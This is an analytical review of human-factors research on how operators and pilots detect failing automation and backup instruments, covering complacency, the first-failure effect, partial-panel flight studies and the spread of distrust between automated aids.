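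Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed the other explanation in 2016. They describe flying as sensemaking, in which pilots continuously try to fit what they observe into their current understanding of the situation. People explain small mismatches in terms of what they already believe. They are surprised when a mismatch is too large to explain this way, and must then form a new understanding. On this account, a pilot may look straight at the backup and read it as agreeing with the primary. The pilots at MIT who asked for a shallower angle fit this description well.

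If the pilot is complacent, an alert or a colleague's prompt to look at the backup may be enough. But if the pilot is misreading the evidence, looking won't help much unless the pilot also knows what the backup would show if the primary were wrong.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the Dutch survey to test the two models against each other. They reasoned that if complacency were the cause, a surprise would reduce trust in the automation, an alert or a colleague would usually reveal the problem, and pilots would blame excessive trust or poor awareness. If sensemaking were the better explanation, trust would not necessarily fall, and pilots would usually discover the problem themselves and blame gaps in their knowledge.

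Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. Most pilots (89%) said they had noticed the problem themselves, while 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot. The Brazilian pilots gave similar answers, with 81% noticing the problem themselves, 17% learning of it from the other crew member and 1% from an alert. When asked about causes, 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results support sensemaking.

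The results are compatible with sensemaking, but they are only weak evidence against complacency. A pilot who decides that the automation worked as designed has no reason to trust it less, whatever caused the surprise. The statistical tests show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, which could be true under either model. A survey of surprises also leaves out the cases that a complacent pilot never noticed.

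The figures on causes are the weakest part. De Boer and Dekker interpret "system malfunction" as a sign that the pilot misunderstood the system, because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. But an event that is rare among flights can still be common among surprises. They also report that pilots blamed too much trust in only 12% of cases, but this is 38 of the 315 reasons given, and pilots could give more than one. Those 38 mentions equal 21% of the 180 surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, as the 63% is, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

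De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports limit what the survey can show. Complacency is especially hard to study this way because people are bad at reporting what they did not look at.

Both surveys found that alerts seldom reveal these problems. A warning system that rarely sounds when the mode is wrong gives pilots little reason to rely on it, because they learn almost nothing about the mode from its silence.

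### The first failure

An experiment can record what people checked, so it can separate the two explanations better than a survey. For *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students in Berlin to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, a red light came on and an automated aid named the fault. The students could accept the diagnosis or check it against the tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each of these stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could tell which ones each student had opened.

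At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis while the underlying readings were correct. This is close to a primary giving plausible wrong answers while its backup still works. It is an easy version, though, because the students already knew from the red light that there was a fault, they had practised diagnosing faults without the aid, and the researchers had warned them always to check its answers.

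For half of the students, this was the aid's first failure. Nine of those 44 (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The other 44 had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session, and only two of them (5%) accepted it. The tendency to miss an aid's first error more often than its later ones is known as the first-failure effect. Only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the true size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after the aid had been working for a while.

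The students who had seen an early failure also checked more. Over the session, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. The gap was small, and nearly everyone in the experiment checked most of what they needed to.

A longer run of correct answers did not lead to more errors, although it should have if complacency grew steadily with good experience. Six of the 44 students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, as did 5 of the 44 who had seen 20. Among those who had never seen a failure, the shorter run produced more errors (6 of 22, against 3 of 22), although a difference that small could easily be chance. Errors depended instead on whether students had ever seen the aid fail.

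The researchers also examined how each of the 11 students had gone wrong. Six had not looked at all the readings they needed, which is complacency in the usual sense. The other five had looked at them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been well below normal. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

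So both explanations are partly right. Some people do not consult the backup, and others look at it without taking in what it shows. Reichenbach and colleagues call the latter "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles the sensemaking account, but the students' reports suggest that they had stopped paying attention to the readings rather than reinterpreted them. People reviewing a failure therefore cannot treat a record of an operator opening the right display as proof that the operator knew what was on it.

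After an early failure, students' trust in the aid fell sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up the loss. Even then, trust stayed below the level among students who had never seen a failure. This gap is reasonable because, with the uniform prior used earlier for the pressure alarm, an aid with 20 successes has an estimated success rate of 95% if it has never failed and 91% if it has failed once. But the students kept checking almost everything as their trust recovered, so someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed the failure's lasting effect on checking.

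Most of the Dutch pilots, by contrast, reported no loss of trust after a surprise. The results may differ because the Berlin aid had made an unmistakable error, while the cockpit automation may have worked exactly as designed. Many pilots probably knew that by the time they answered the survey.

Airline pilots get few chances to learn from failures as the students did, because their equipment rarely fails. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, argues that long exposure to reliable systems and standard procedures erodes crews' knowledge and flexibility, so that even a known fault can baffle them when it occurs. He also points out that the decision aids pilots learn for emergencies begin with recognising the failure, which pilots can't do if the failure is obscure. He bases his argument on a review of accidents and earlier research rather than an experiment, so his explanation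 of why crews struggle is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often they do. If he is right, a pilot may well face a real failure before ever having practised detecting one without warning.

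## How well do people work from backup instruments?

When pilots practise for an instrument failure, an instructor usually covers the attitude indicator and tells them it has failed. This teaches them to fly on the other instruments, but not to notice a failure or work out which instrument is wrong. Accident records don't show how well pilots manage the whole task, because they leave out everyone who coped. Bruce Landsberg writes in AOPA's *The 90-Percent Solution* that there is no way of knowing how many pilots did. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly disable the instruments during a flight and record what the pilot does.

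### Forty-one pilots in real aircraft

In *General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System*, Roy and Beringer (2002) tested 41 pilots, all qualified to fly in cloud. Twenty-five flew a Piper Archer, a simple single-engined aeroplane, and 16 flew a faster, more complex Beechcraft Bonanza. The pilots did not know what the study was about. Roy, who flew with them, says in AOPA's *When up is down* that she had advertised for volunteers to fly approaches with new avionics.

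Each pilot wore a hood with polarised eyepieces, and polarised sheets covered the lower part of the windows, so the pilot could see the instruments but very little outside. Roy acted as both safety pilot and air traffic controller. Before the flight, a mechanic disconnected the engine-driven pump, so the gyroscopes ran on a standby pump. After a practice approach, the pilot climbed towards another airport. During the climb, Roy switched off the vacuum supply, and the gyroscopes slowed down gradually, as they would in a real failure.

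All the Archer pilots lost both the attitude indicator and the heading indicator. Five of them had practised partial-panel flying for 30 minutes on a desktop simulator beforehand, and eight had a low-vacuum warning light on the panel. The Bonanza's heading indicator is electric, so it keeps working when the vacuum pump fails. Four Bonanza pilots kept it, but Roy cut its power for the other 12. The pump and the electric heading indicator would rarely fail together in service.

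| Aircraft and group | Instruments lost | Pilots | Average time to report a problem | Lost control | Did not complete the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer, no help | Attitude and heading | 12 | 7.3 minutes | 0 | 3 |
| Archer, practice beforehand | Attitude and heading | 5 | 4.9 minutes | 0 | 3 |
| Archer, warning light | Attitude and heading | 8 | 7.9 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| Bonanza | Attitude only | 4 | 4.6 minutes | 0 | 1 |
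| Bonanza | Attitude and heading | 12 | 2.6 minutes | 4 | 4 |

Roy took over if the aircraft was close to a stall, its bank was approaching 60 degrees, or its speed was approaching the maximum and still increasing. She never had to in the Archer, and 17 of those 25 pilots (68%) completed an approach on partial panel. In the Bonanza, she took over from four of the 16 pilots. Roy and Beringer think those four flights would probably have ended in fatal crashes. Two of the four pilots had plenty of experience in Bonanzas.

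All four pilots who lost control had lost both instruments, which suggests that a working heading indicator protected the pilots who still had one. But only four pilots did. Even if the indicator made no difference, all four losses of control would have occurred among the pilots without one about 27% of the time.

The times in the table run from when Roy cut the supply to when the pilot first said something was wrong. They overstate how long the instruments misled the pilots, because the gyroscopes took time to run down and some pilots tried to adjust the attitude indicator before speaking up. Even so, Archer pilots flew for an average of almost seven minutes before reporting a problem.

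### What pilots did with the failed instruments

Eighteen of the 25 Archer pilots (72%) left the failed instruments uncovered. They tended to keep looking at those instruments as they scanned the panel, and found this distracting. According to AOPA's early account of the flights, every Archer pilot correctly identified the vacuum failure, so these pilots were looking at readings they knew were wrong. Among the pilots who covered the instruments, one had brought suction-cup covers, one used dollar bills and three used torn-up approach charts.

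Habit could explain this even if pilots don't trust the failed instrument. They have practised for years a scan centred on the attitude indicator, and their eyes return to it. Flying's *Partial Panel Paranoia* warns that a moving attitude indicator is harder to ignore than pilots expect. As its gyroscope slows, the instrument still shows banks to either side but increasingly exaggerates them, so a pilot who glances at it may see a reading that partly agrees with the turn indicator.

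Roy points out that none of the pilots who covered their instruments lost control. This is weaker evidence for covering them than it sounds, because no Archer pilot lost control, whether or not they covered the instruments, and only one Bonanza pilot covered them. That pilot flew without difficulty. The pilots also chose whether to cover the instruments, so those who did may have been better prepared.

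Only one of the eight Archer pilots with a warning light noticed it. The other seven may have failed to see the light, not disbelieved it. It was small and dim, the hood blocked most of the pilots' side vision, and AOPA's *Joint ASF/FAA study finds pilots with proper training better able to cope* adds that the light was hard to see in daylight. A light too dim to see has the same effect as one that fails to come on. In an earlier simulator study, a similar light was among the first signs that pilots noticed.

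The suction gauge was on the far right of the panel, and only one of the 25 Archer pilots noticed it at the start of the failure. The others used it to confirm the failure after the instruments were obviously wrong. The gauge was still useful then because it showed which instruments shared the fault.

Pilots could also ask the controller for help. All but one of the Archer pilots reported the problem, but only seven declared an emergency. None of the Bonanza pilots declared one, although they asked for assistance. Roy was surprised that so many pilots made so little use of the controller.

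### Which backups made the difference

Beringer and Ball compared several sets of backups a year earlier, in *When gauges fail and clouds are tall, we miss the horizon most of all* (2001). They tested 60 pilots in two simulators that did not move, one of a Piper Malibu, a fast and complex aircraft, and one of a Cessna 172, a simple one. The vacuum supply failed without warning. Roy and Beringer summarise the results but give the number of pilots for only two of the groups. The percentages and the total of 60 are consistent with about 12 pilots in each of the other groups.

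| Simulator | Arrangement | Pilots | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malibu | Vacuum heading indicator, which failed with the attitude indicator | 12 | 83% |
| Malibu | Electric heading indicator, which kept working | 11 | 27% |
| Malibu | Second attitude indicator in place of the turn indicator | about 12 | 33% |
| Malibu | Second attitude indicator, electric heading indicator and turn indicator | about 12 | 8% |
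| Cessna 172 | Warning flag on the attitude indicator | about 12 | 8% |

Pilots failed if they lost control, exceeded the aircraft's limits or would have hit the ground.

The strongest comparison is between the two types of heading indicator. Ten of the 12 pilots failed when their heading indicator stopped when the pump did, compared with three of the 11 who had an electric one. If the electric instrument made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear only about 1% of the time.

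A heading indicator shows neither pitch nor bank, but the pilot can infer from a steady heading that the wings are probably close to level. The compass gives the same information, but the pilot has to look away from the main instruments to read it. The electric heading indicator was steady and in its usual place. Evidently, an indirect backup can help a great deal if it is easy to read.

The FAA allows a second attitude indicator in place of the turn indicator. This should be easier still to use because it shows pitch and bank directly. Yet a third of the pilots who had one failed, about the same proportion as with the electric heading indicator. Roy and Beringer do not specify which heading indicator these pilots had. If it was the one that stopped working with the pump, the second attitude indicator reduced pilot failures from 83% to 33%. If it was the electric one, the second attitude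 indicator made no clear difference.

Either way, about four pilots failed with a working attitude indicator in front of them. They may have failed because they had two attitude indicators that disagreed and no turn indicator to help them tell which was right. Turner says in *Partial Panel Tools* that pilots with this arrangement must still compare both indicators with the other instruments to find out which has failed. The group with a second attitude indicator, a working heading indicator and a turn indicator failed least often, which fits this explanation. But the difference between 33% and 8% is only about three pilots, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

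Turner recommends "majority rule," in which the pilot looks for the instruments that agree and suspects the one that doesn't. But attitude and heading indicators that share a pump should not count as two independent readings against the turn indicator. Turner reduces the risk of this mistake by having pilots first look for warning flags and check the suction gauge.

If that doesn't settle the matter, he suggests a test. The pilot holds what looks like level flight, raises the nose by about two degrees and checks that the altimeter and vertical speed indicator respond. The pilot then levels the nose, banks about five degrees to the right and checks the instruments that should show a turn. An instrument that doesn't respond as it should is probably the faulty one. Like raising the pressure to test the plant's alarm, this gives the pilot evidence about how the instruments are working now.

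The Cessna pilots did as well as the best-equipped Malibu pilots. The warning flag may have helped, but the Cessna simulator was also more stable in roll, so it was less likely to drift into a steep bank while the pilot worked out what was wrong.

Even a direct backup can be awkward to use. Turner notes that aeroplanes with glass cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials, must also carry a separate attitude indicator, altimeter and airspeed indicator. He thinks the biggest limit on the standby attitude indicator's usefulness in some models is its position. *Flight with Partial Panel*, from a US Navy training manual, warns that the two-inch standby in one jet can make fine control harder, and that pilots should not fixate on it because it is in an unfamiliar place.

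Moving the standby closer to the main display has drawbacks too. Aviation Today's *Safety Getting Your Attitude Together* (2003) reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board wanted standby instruments in the pilot's normal line of vision. One pilot objected that putting the two attitude displays side by side could disrupt the usual scan. Both views are practical judgements. Roy and Beringer could not test them because neither of their aircraft had a second attitude indicator.

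### Why pilots did better in the air

Pilots in simulators lost control much more often than pilots in real aircraft. Martinez (2000) ran 24 flights for AOPA's safety foundation in simulators of the Cessna 208 and 210 with the motion turned off. The vacuum pump failed after about 40 minutes. Sixteen pilots lost control, and 12 flights ended in a crash. Among pilots who lost both the attitude and heading indicators in a complex aircraft, 83% failed in the Malibu simulator, compared with 33% in the real Bonanza.

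AOPA's explanation is that pilots in a real aircraft can also feel it turn or speed up, which a fixed simulator cannot reproduce. But *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* shows that these sensations can also mislead pilots. In that experiment, a moving simulator made airline pilots feel a roll in one direction, and then the attitude indicator showed a bank in the other. The first time this happened, 38.9% of the pilots rolled the wrong way, compared with 6.9% without the earlier roll motion. So in real cloud, motion might help some pilots notice a turn but cause others to start one by mistake.

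The test flights also gave pilots help they would not get in cloud. They flew in clear weather, and Roy and Beringer suspect that some pilots noticed shadows moving across the cockpit or glimpsed the outside when they tilted their heads. The volunteers were probably more skilled than average, and they had a safety pilot beside them. Roy and Beringer conclude that the true rate of serious trouble lies somewhere between the simulator and flight results.

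AOPA had a stake in how people understood these results because it represents the owners of such aircraft. When the US network ABC reported that half the pilots had failed a simulator test, AOPA protested that ABC had not mentioned that they all coped after training. When AOPA announced the flight results, it said that all the Archer pilots successfully concluded the flight, although eight of the 25 had not completed the approach.

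### Late detection, lack of skill or wrong weighting

A pilot who loses control after an instrument fails may have noticed the failure too late or may not be skilled enough at flying on the remaining instruments. The pilot may also be weighting the instruments wrongly, giving the failed one too much influence or the backup too little. All three problems can produce the same spiral towards the ground, but each needs a different remedy.

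Late detection can't be the whole explanation. The Bonanza pilots who lost both instruments reported the problem an average of two minutes sooner than those who lost one, probably because the heading indicator had a warning flag, but theirs was the only group in which anyone lost control. In the Archer, the five pilots who had practised beforehand had the shortest average time, but three did not complete the approach, compared with five of the other 20. These groups are small, and the differences in time among the Archer groups could be due to chance.

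Averages can also hide differences between pilots. Turner writes that a quarter of the Bonanza pilots entered a spiral before they recognised the failure. Roy and Beringer don't report this, but they also give no separate detection times for the four pilots who lost control, so late detection may still have been the cause for some of them.

Brou, Doane and colleagues (2007), in *Pilot Expertise and Instrument Failure*, removed the need for pilots to detect the failure themselves. They told pilots in advance that an instrument would fail, then simulated a slow vacuum failure that affected the attitude indicator. A notice in large letters stayed on the panel throughout the failure. Novices with about 95 hours of flying experience still strayed significantly further from the correct flight path than they had in routine flight. They may have lacked the skill to use the other instruments, or they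 may have kept following the attitude indicator despite the notice.

A much older experiment shows that lack of skill alone can make pilots lose control. In 1954, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron took away the outside view from 20 pilots who had never flown on instruments (described by Roy and Beringer). All the instruments worked, so the pilots had no failure to detect and no reason to distrust them. Nineteen entered a tightening, descending turn within three minutes on average, and the other stalled the aircraft.

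The evidence on whether experience helped Roy and Beringer's qualified pilots is mixed. Nine of the 12 Archer pilots with more than three hours of recent instrument flying had no trouble controlling the aircraft, compared with four of the other 13. But no measure of experience correlated significantly with performance in the Archer. In what appears to be the Bonanza group, pilots with more total hours in command controlled the aircraft better.

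Skill with one set of backups may not carry over to another. Most partial-panel practice covers the loss of the attitude indicator, and *Partial Panel Paranoia* mentions signs that pilots who practise nothing else can have serious trouble if an electrical failure takes out the turn indicator and an electric heading indicator. A blockage in the port that senses outside air pressure can corrupt the airspeed indicator, altimeter and vertical speed indicator together. Pilots use these instruments to infer pitch when the attitude indicator fails. When the port is blocked, the attitude indicator is the one to trust, so a pilot who has learned to distrust it whenever the instruments disagree would rely on the wrong instruments.

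Of the three explanations, these studies tested wrong weighting the least. The 18 Archer pilots who left their failed instruments uncovered may have given them too much weight, but even if they looked at those instruments, they may not have steered by them. Researchers could separate the three explanations by randomly assigning pilots to three conditions. If they announce the failure and cover the failed instrument, poor flying must come mostly from lack of skill. If they announce the failure but leave the instrument visible, wrong weighting can also make the flying worse. If they leave it visible and say nothing, late detection can make the flying worse still.

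Ordinary training resembles the condition with the instrument covered, while Brou and colleagues used an announced failure and Roy and Beringer used an unannounced one. The results of these studies are hard to compare because the pilots, aircraft and measures all differed. All 24 pilots in the Martinez study could handle the failure after training, but this doesn't separate the explanations either, because they may have become quicker to notice the failure, better at using the backups or more willing to ignore the failed instrument.

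Even the experiment with three conditions would not show whether a pilot trusted the failed instrument too much or the backup too little. Eye tracking could provide some evidence. In *Research on Flight Training Optimization with Instrument Failure*, pilots in a simulator climbed 1,000 feet after the main attitude display failed but the standby still worked, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Such a record can show how often a pilot looks back at the failed display, but glances at the standby are harder to interpret. A pilot who watches the standby closely may be relying on it or repeatedly checking it out of doubt.

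## Does the failure of one monitor lower trust in the others?

A pilot whose main display has failed might still trust the standby as much as before, or might begin to doubt every instrument on the panel. To find out how far doubt spreads, researchers give people several automated tools, make one unreliable and measure how people treat the rest. Many of these tools are diagnostic aids, each of which monitors a gauge and indicates whether something is wrong.

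### Two accounts

People who show component-specific trust judge each tool on its own record. If one of four alarms starts going off for no reason, they trust that alarm less and the other three as much as before. This is reasonable because it lets them keep using the three alarms that still work.

People who show system-wide trust treat the tools as one unit, so the faulty alarm lowers their trust in all four. A busy operator may not have the memory and attention to keep track of each tool separately. Tools on the same panel may also share a maker, a power supply or a technician, so a fault in one can be evidence about the others, and a single judgement of the whole panel will sometimes be about right.

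Most results fall between these two extremes. Trust drops most for the faulty tool and by a smaller amount for the rest, which researchers call a "pull-down" effect. Lopez and colleagues count any spread as system-wide trust, so the component-specific account holds only if trust in the other tools doesn't change at all. An experiment with too few participants to detect a change can seem to show none. So it is more useful to ask how far trust in the sound tools falls than which account is true.

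### Operators who doubted only the faulty part

The first experiments suggested that people trust each component separately. In studies published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Lopez and colleagues report that trust in one subsystem could change without a change in trust in the others.

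*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. A fault affected trust gradually, over several trials. A model based on operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control, and their individual biases accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, as Muir and Moray also found. If distrust spread to a backup, people might therefore watch it more closely.

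The pasteurisation plant differs from a panel of monitors in important ways. Its automation controlled the process instead of reporting on it. An operator who distrusted a controller could take over by hand, but a pilot flying in cloud cannot replace a failed artificial horizon by looking outside. The participants also worked with the plant over several days, which gave them time to learn how each part behaved.

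### Distrust spreads between gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, got the opposite result. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges while following a moving target, a simulation of flying an uncrewed aircraft. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

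Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe the journal version of this experiment, in which an aid could be 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. They point out that the participants all came from one university and that, with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. A person who doubted the whole system would therefore have been right about half of it.

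Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one faulty one. They removed the tracking task and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. The faulty aid still lowered trust in the perfect ones. This counts against the idea that people judge the aids as a group only when a second task, such as tracking, keeps them too busy to judge each one.

Participants may have pooled their trust partly because they couldn't tell which aid was making the mistakes, but that can't be the whole explanation. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on performance improved results overall, but the participants' rate of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide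 pattern.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used the largest set, with eight gauges. The first aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed problems for others. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published the full study as *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013).

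The number of aids matters because averaging would dilute one bad aid among many good ones. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are 100% reliable, the average is 85% for two aids, 92.5% for four and about 96% for eight. A person who judged every aid by the average would therefore have little reason to doubt any of the eight. If people still become noticeably more cautious with eight aids, they may be remembering the errors better than the successes, or reacting to the errors without estimating reliability.

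### False alarms spread more distrust than misses

Tunstall and colleagues also measured compliance with alarms and reliance on silence separately. False alarms from the faulty aid reduced both measures for the perfect aids more than misses did.

False alarms may damage trust more than misses do because they are harder to overlook. Each one makes the operator check a gauge and find nothing wrong, whereas an operator may never learn of a miss. If so, how far distrust spreads would depend on how noticeable the errors are as well as how many there are.

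The fall in reliance is hard to justify. Even a participant who suspected that all eight aids sounded too easily would have reason to doubt only their alarms, not their silence. The same applies to the pressure alarm that a power failure might have left sounding.

An overseer whose primary monitor kept raising false alarms may come to doubt the backup's silence as well as its alarms.

### Distrust between drones

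Reading gauges is a simple task, so later researchers tested one closer to real supervision. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had participants supervise four simulated drones that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 161 students could accept each identification or first look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds.

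In half of the groups, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. In the remaining groups, all four were always right. Some participants received each drone's accuracy rate before they started and feedback after every response, while the rest received neither.

When one of the four drones was inaccurate and participants didn't know which, they gave all four similar trust ratings and checked them about equally. Checking every drone can be reasonable when a person suspects errors but can't tell which drone is making them.

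The participants who had information about each drone's performance rated the faulty drone below the other three, so the information did help them tell the drones apart. But Walliser and colleagues found that these participants rated the perfect drones as less trustworthy when one of the four was faulty. They also checked photographs more often, spent longer on them and made more mistakes. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of each drone's performance may not be enough to stop distrust of one drone from spreading to the others.

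This is the clearest case of an error in these experiments, because the participants had figures showing that their doubts about three of the drones were unfounded. The information improved their trust ratings more than their performance. Someone who has just learned that one drone is unreliable may start checking everything, because that is easier than following a different rule for each drone. The extra checks would then come from habit and might not reflect what the person believes about any one drone.

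The experiments with gauges and drones also make caution look worse than it usually is. The working tools never made a mistake, so anyone who disagreed with one was wrong. Real backups do make mistakes, so a person who checks one will sometimes catch an error.

### What people say about imagined failures

Other researchers have used surveys. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had explained there was no emergency. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at their seat, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, then rated their trust in the light and four other devices, including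 the antilock brakes.

In both surveys, people who had read about a failure gave lower ratings. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust had spread to devices the participants had no information about. But their main statistical test averages the ratings of all five devices, including the one that failed, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the other four.

In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave a similar oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India. Participants in both countries reported less trust in the other devices on the aircraft, the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The Americans gave more extreme ratings.

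Some of this loss of trust seems reasonable. A passenger might infer from one fault that the airline maintains its aircraft badly, which would be some reason to doubt the maintenance manager, the landing gear and perhaps the chief executive. It is less clear why a faulty mask system should make passengers doubt the flight attendants.

Emotion may explain part of the loss of trust. In the surveys by Rice and colleagues, the only personal trait that predicted this loss was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the aircraft's working devices and 18% in the car's. Age, income, education and experience with automation did not improve the prediction. Mehta and Rice also report that the failure affected trust partly through emotion.

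Rice and colleagues could not compare anyone's trust before and after the failure, because each person rated the devices only once. They instead estimated each person's loss of trust by subtracting that person's rating from the average rating of people who had read about no failure. Someone who distrusts all machines would therefore appear to have lost a great deal of trust, even if the imagined failure had changed nothing. People also reported their feelings after rating the devices, so the ratings may have influenced the feelings they reported.

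Even without these problems, a rating of an imagined failure is weak evidence about behaviour. A passenger who distrusts the landing gear doesn't have to do anything about it, while a pilot still has to land the plane. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not trained operators and that people may not act as they say they would.

### Making the tools seem separate

When one tool fails, people may lose trust in the others because the tools seem alike. Kluck and colleagues tested this in 2018 with four drones, as Lopez and colleagues describe. Half of the participants supervised drones that looked similar, and the other half supervised drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes. Distrust spread in both groups. The participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone.

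Lopez and colleagues therefore gave the tools separate identities. Their 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, by moving a slider or handing the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, while the rest had four, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials, but the living-room lights failed 40% of the time in the next 48. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 at the end of each stage.

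| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the faulty living room. Lopez and colleagues take this as evidence that separate voices lead people to judge each component on its own. But with one voice, trust in the three fault-free rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues still call this system-wide trust, because one room's faults had changed how people rated the others. The rise looks more like a contrast effect, in which a good tool seems better beside a bad one, than a spread of distrust. The separate voices may have stopped ratings from influencing each other, but this experiment can't show that they stop distrust from spreading, because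 distrust didn't spread in the one-voice group either.

Lopez and colleagues consider another explanation, that the one-voice students were simply learning how good the sound rooms were. The students did have room to learn, since they had used each room's automation only about four times before the first rating and gave perfect tools an average score of less than 50. But the four-voice students went on to use the sound rooms another 16 or 17 times each without an error, and their ratings did not rise. So learning alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

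Students' use of the automation fell for the living room in both groups, from 35% of trials to 28% with one voice and to 22% with four. For the other rooms, it rose from about a third of trials to about half with one voice and hardly changed with four, although the overall pattern did not differ significantly between the two groups. Whatever the students said about trust, they did not use the automation much less in any of the rooms where it worked properly after the living room's faults.

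In *Multi-device trust transfer*, Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing one device succeed raises trust in another. They showed 600 people online an animation of a self-driving car parking itself. Before and after, participants rated a different device, either another self-driving vehicle or a delivery drone. Ratings rose for both, and not clearly more for the vehicle than for the drone. The rise in general trust was smaller when each device had its own animated character with a distinct name and voice.

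This supports the idea that separate identities limit the spread, though the effect was small and concerned gains in trust, which may not spread the way losses do. Everyone in the experiment also watched the first animation, so there was no comparison group that rated the second device twice without seeing anything in between. Some of the rise could have come from participants growing used to the questions.

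### Different jobs, more time and more freedom

One tool's failure may be less likely to lower trust in the others when the tools do different jobs than when they only look different. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) had people supervise three automated tasks that differed in both appearance and function. The automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable in the second of three blocks, and trust fell for that task only. Atchley tried to repair the lost trust before the third block but failed.

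This result agrees with Lee and Moray's, but it adds little support for component-specific trust. Atchley reports that coding faults in the dial task compromised the findings. That task was one of the two unaffected by the original failure, so it was not a proper test of whether distrust had spread.

It is unclear what people count as one system. The passengers who blamed the chief executive for an oxygen mask were treating the whole airline as one. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) notes that few if any earlier studies had examined how users define the limits of a system. To study this, it measured the similarity and functional relatedness of six human crew members and six automated components, along with trust.

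Lopez and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the early plant studies and the later gauge studies disagree. One is how long the studies lasted. Only three ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most of the others lasted about an hour or less, and people new to a system may treat it as one thing until they have learned its parts.

The other possible reason is decisional freedom, Lopez and colleagues' term for how much choice people have in how they use the automation. In many of the studies that found system-wide trust, participants faced time limits, a hard main task or a second task. The students setting lights had no deadline, no penalty for mistakes and an easy alternative to the automation.

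Both ideas are plausible, but no study has tested them separately. People had more time, more freedom and more varied subsystems in Lee and Moray's plant than in the gauge experiments, and any of these could explain the difference. An instrument failure in flight mixes these conditions, which makes its effect on trust hard to predict. The pilot may have known the panel for years, which should favour component-specific trust, but has very little time and no choice about using the remaining instruments.

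### People differ

An average can also hide differences between people. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang, who looked at how each participant judged one automated agent when another was present. Some participants showed assimilation, where their opinion of one agent moved towards their opinion of the other. Some showed contrast, where the two opinions moved apart, and others showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

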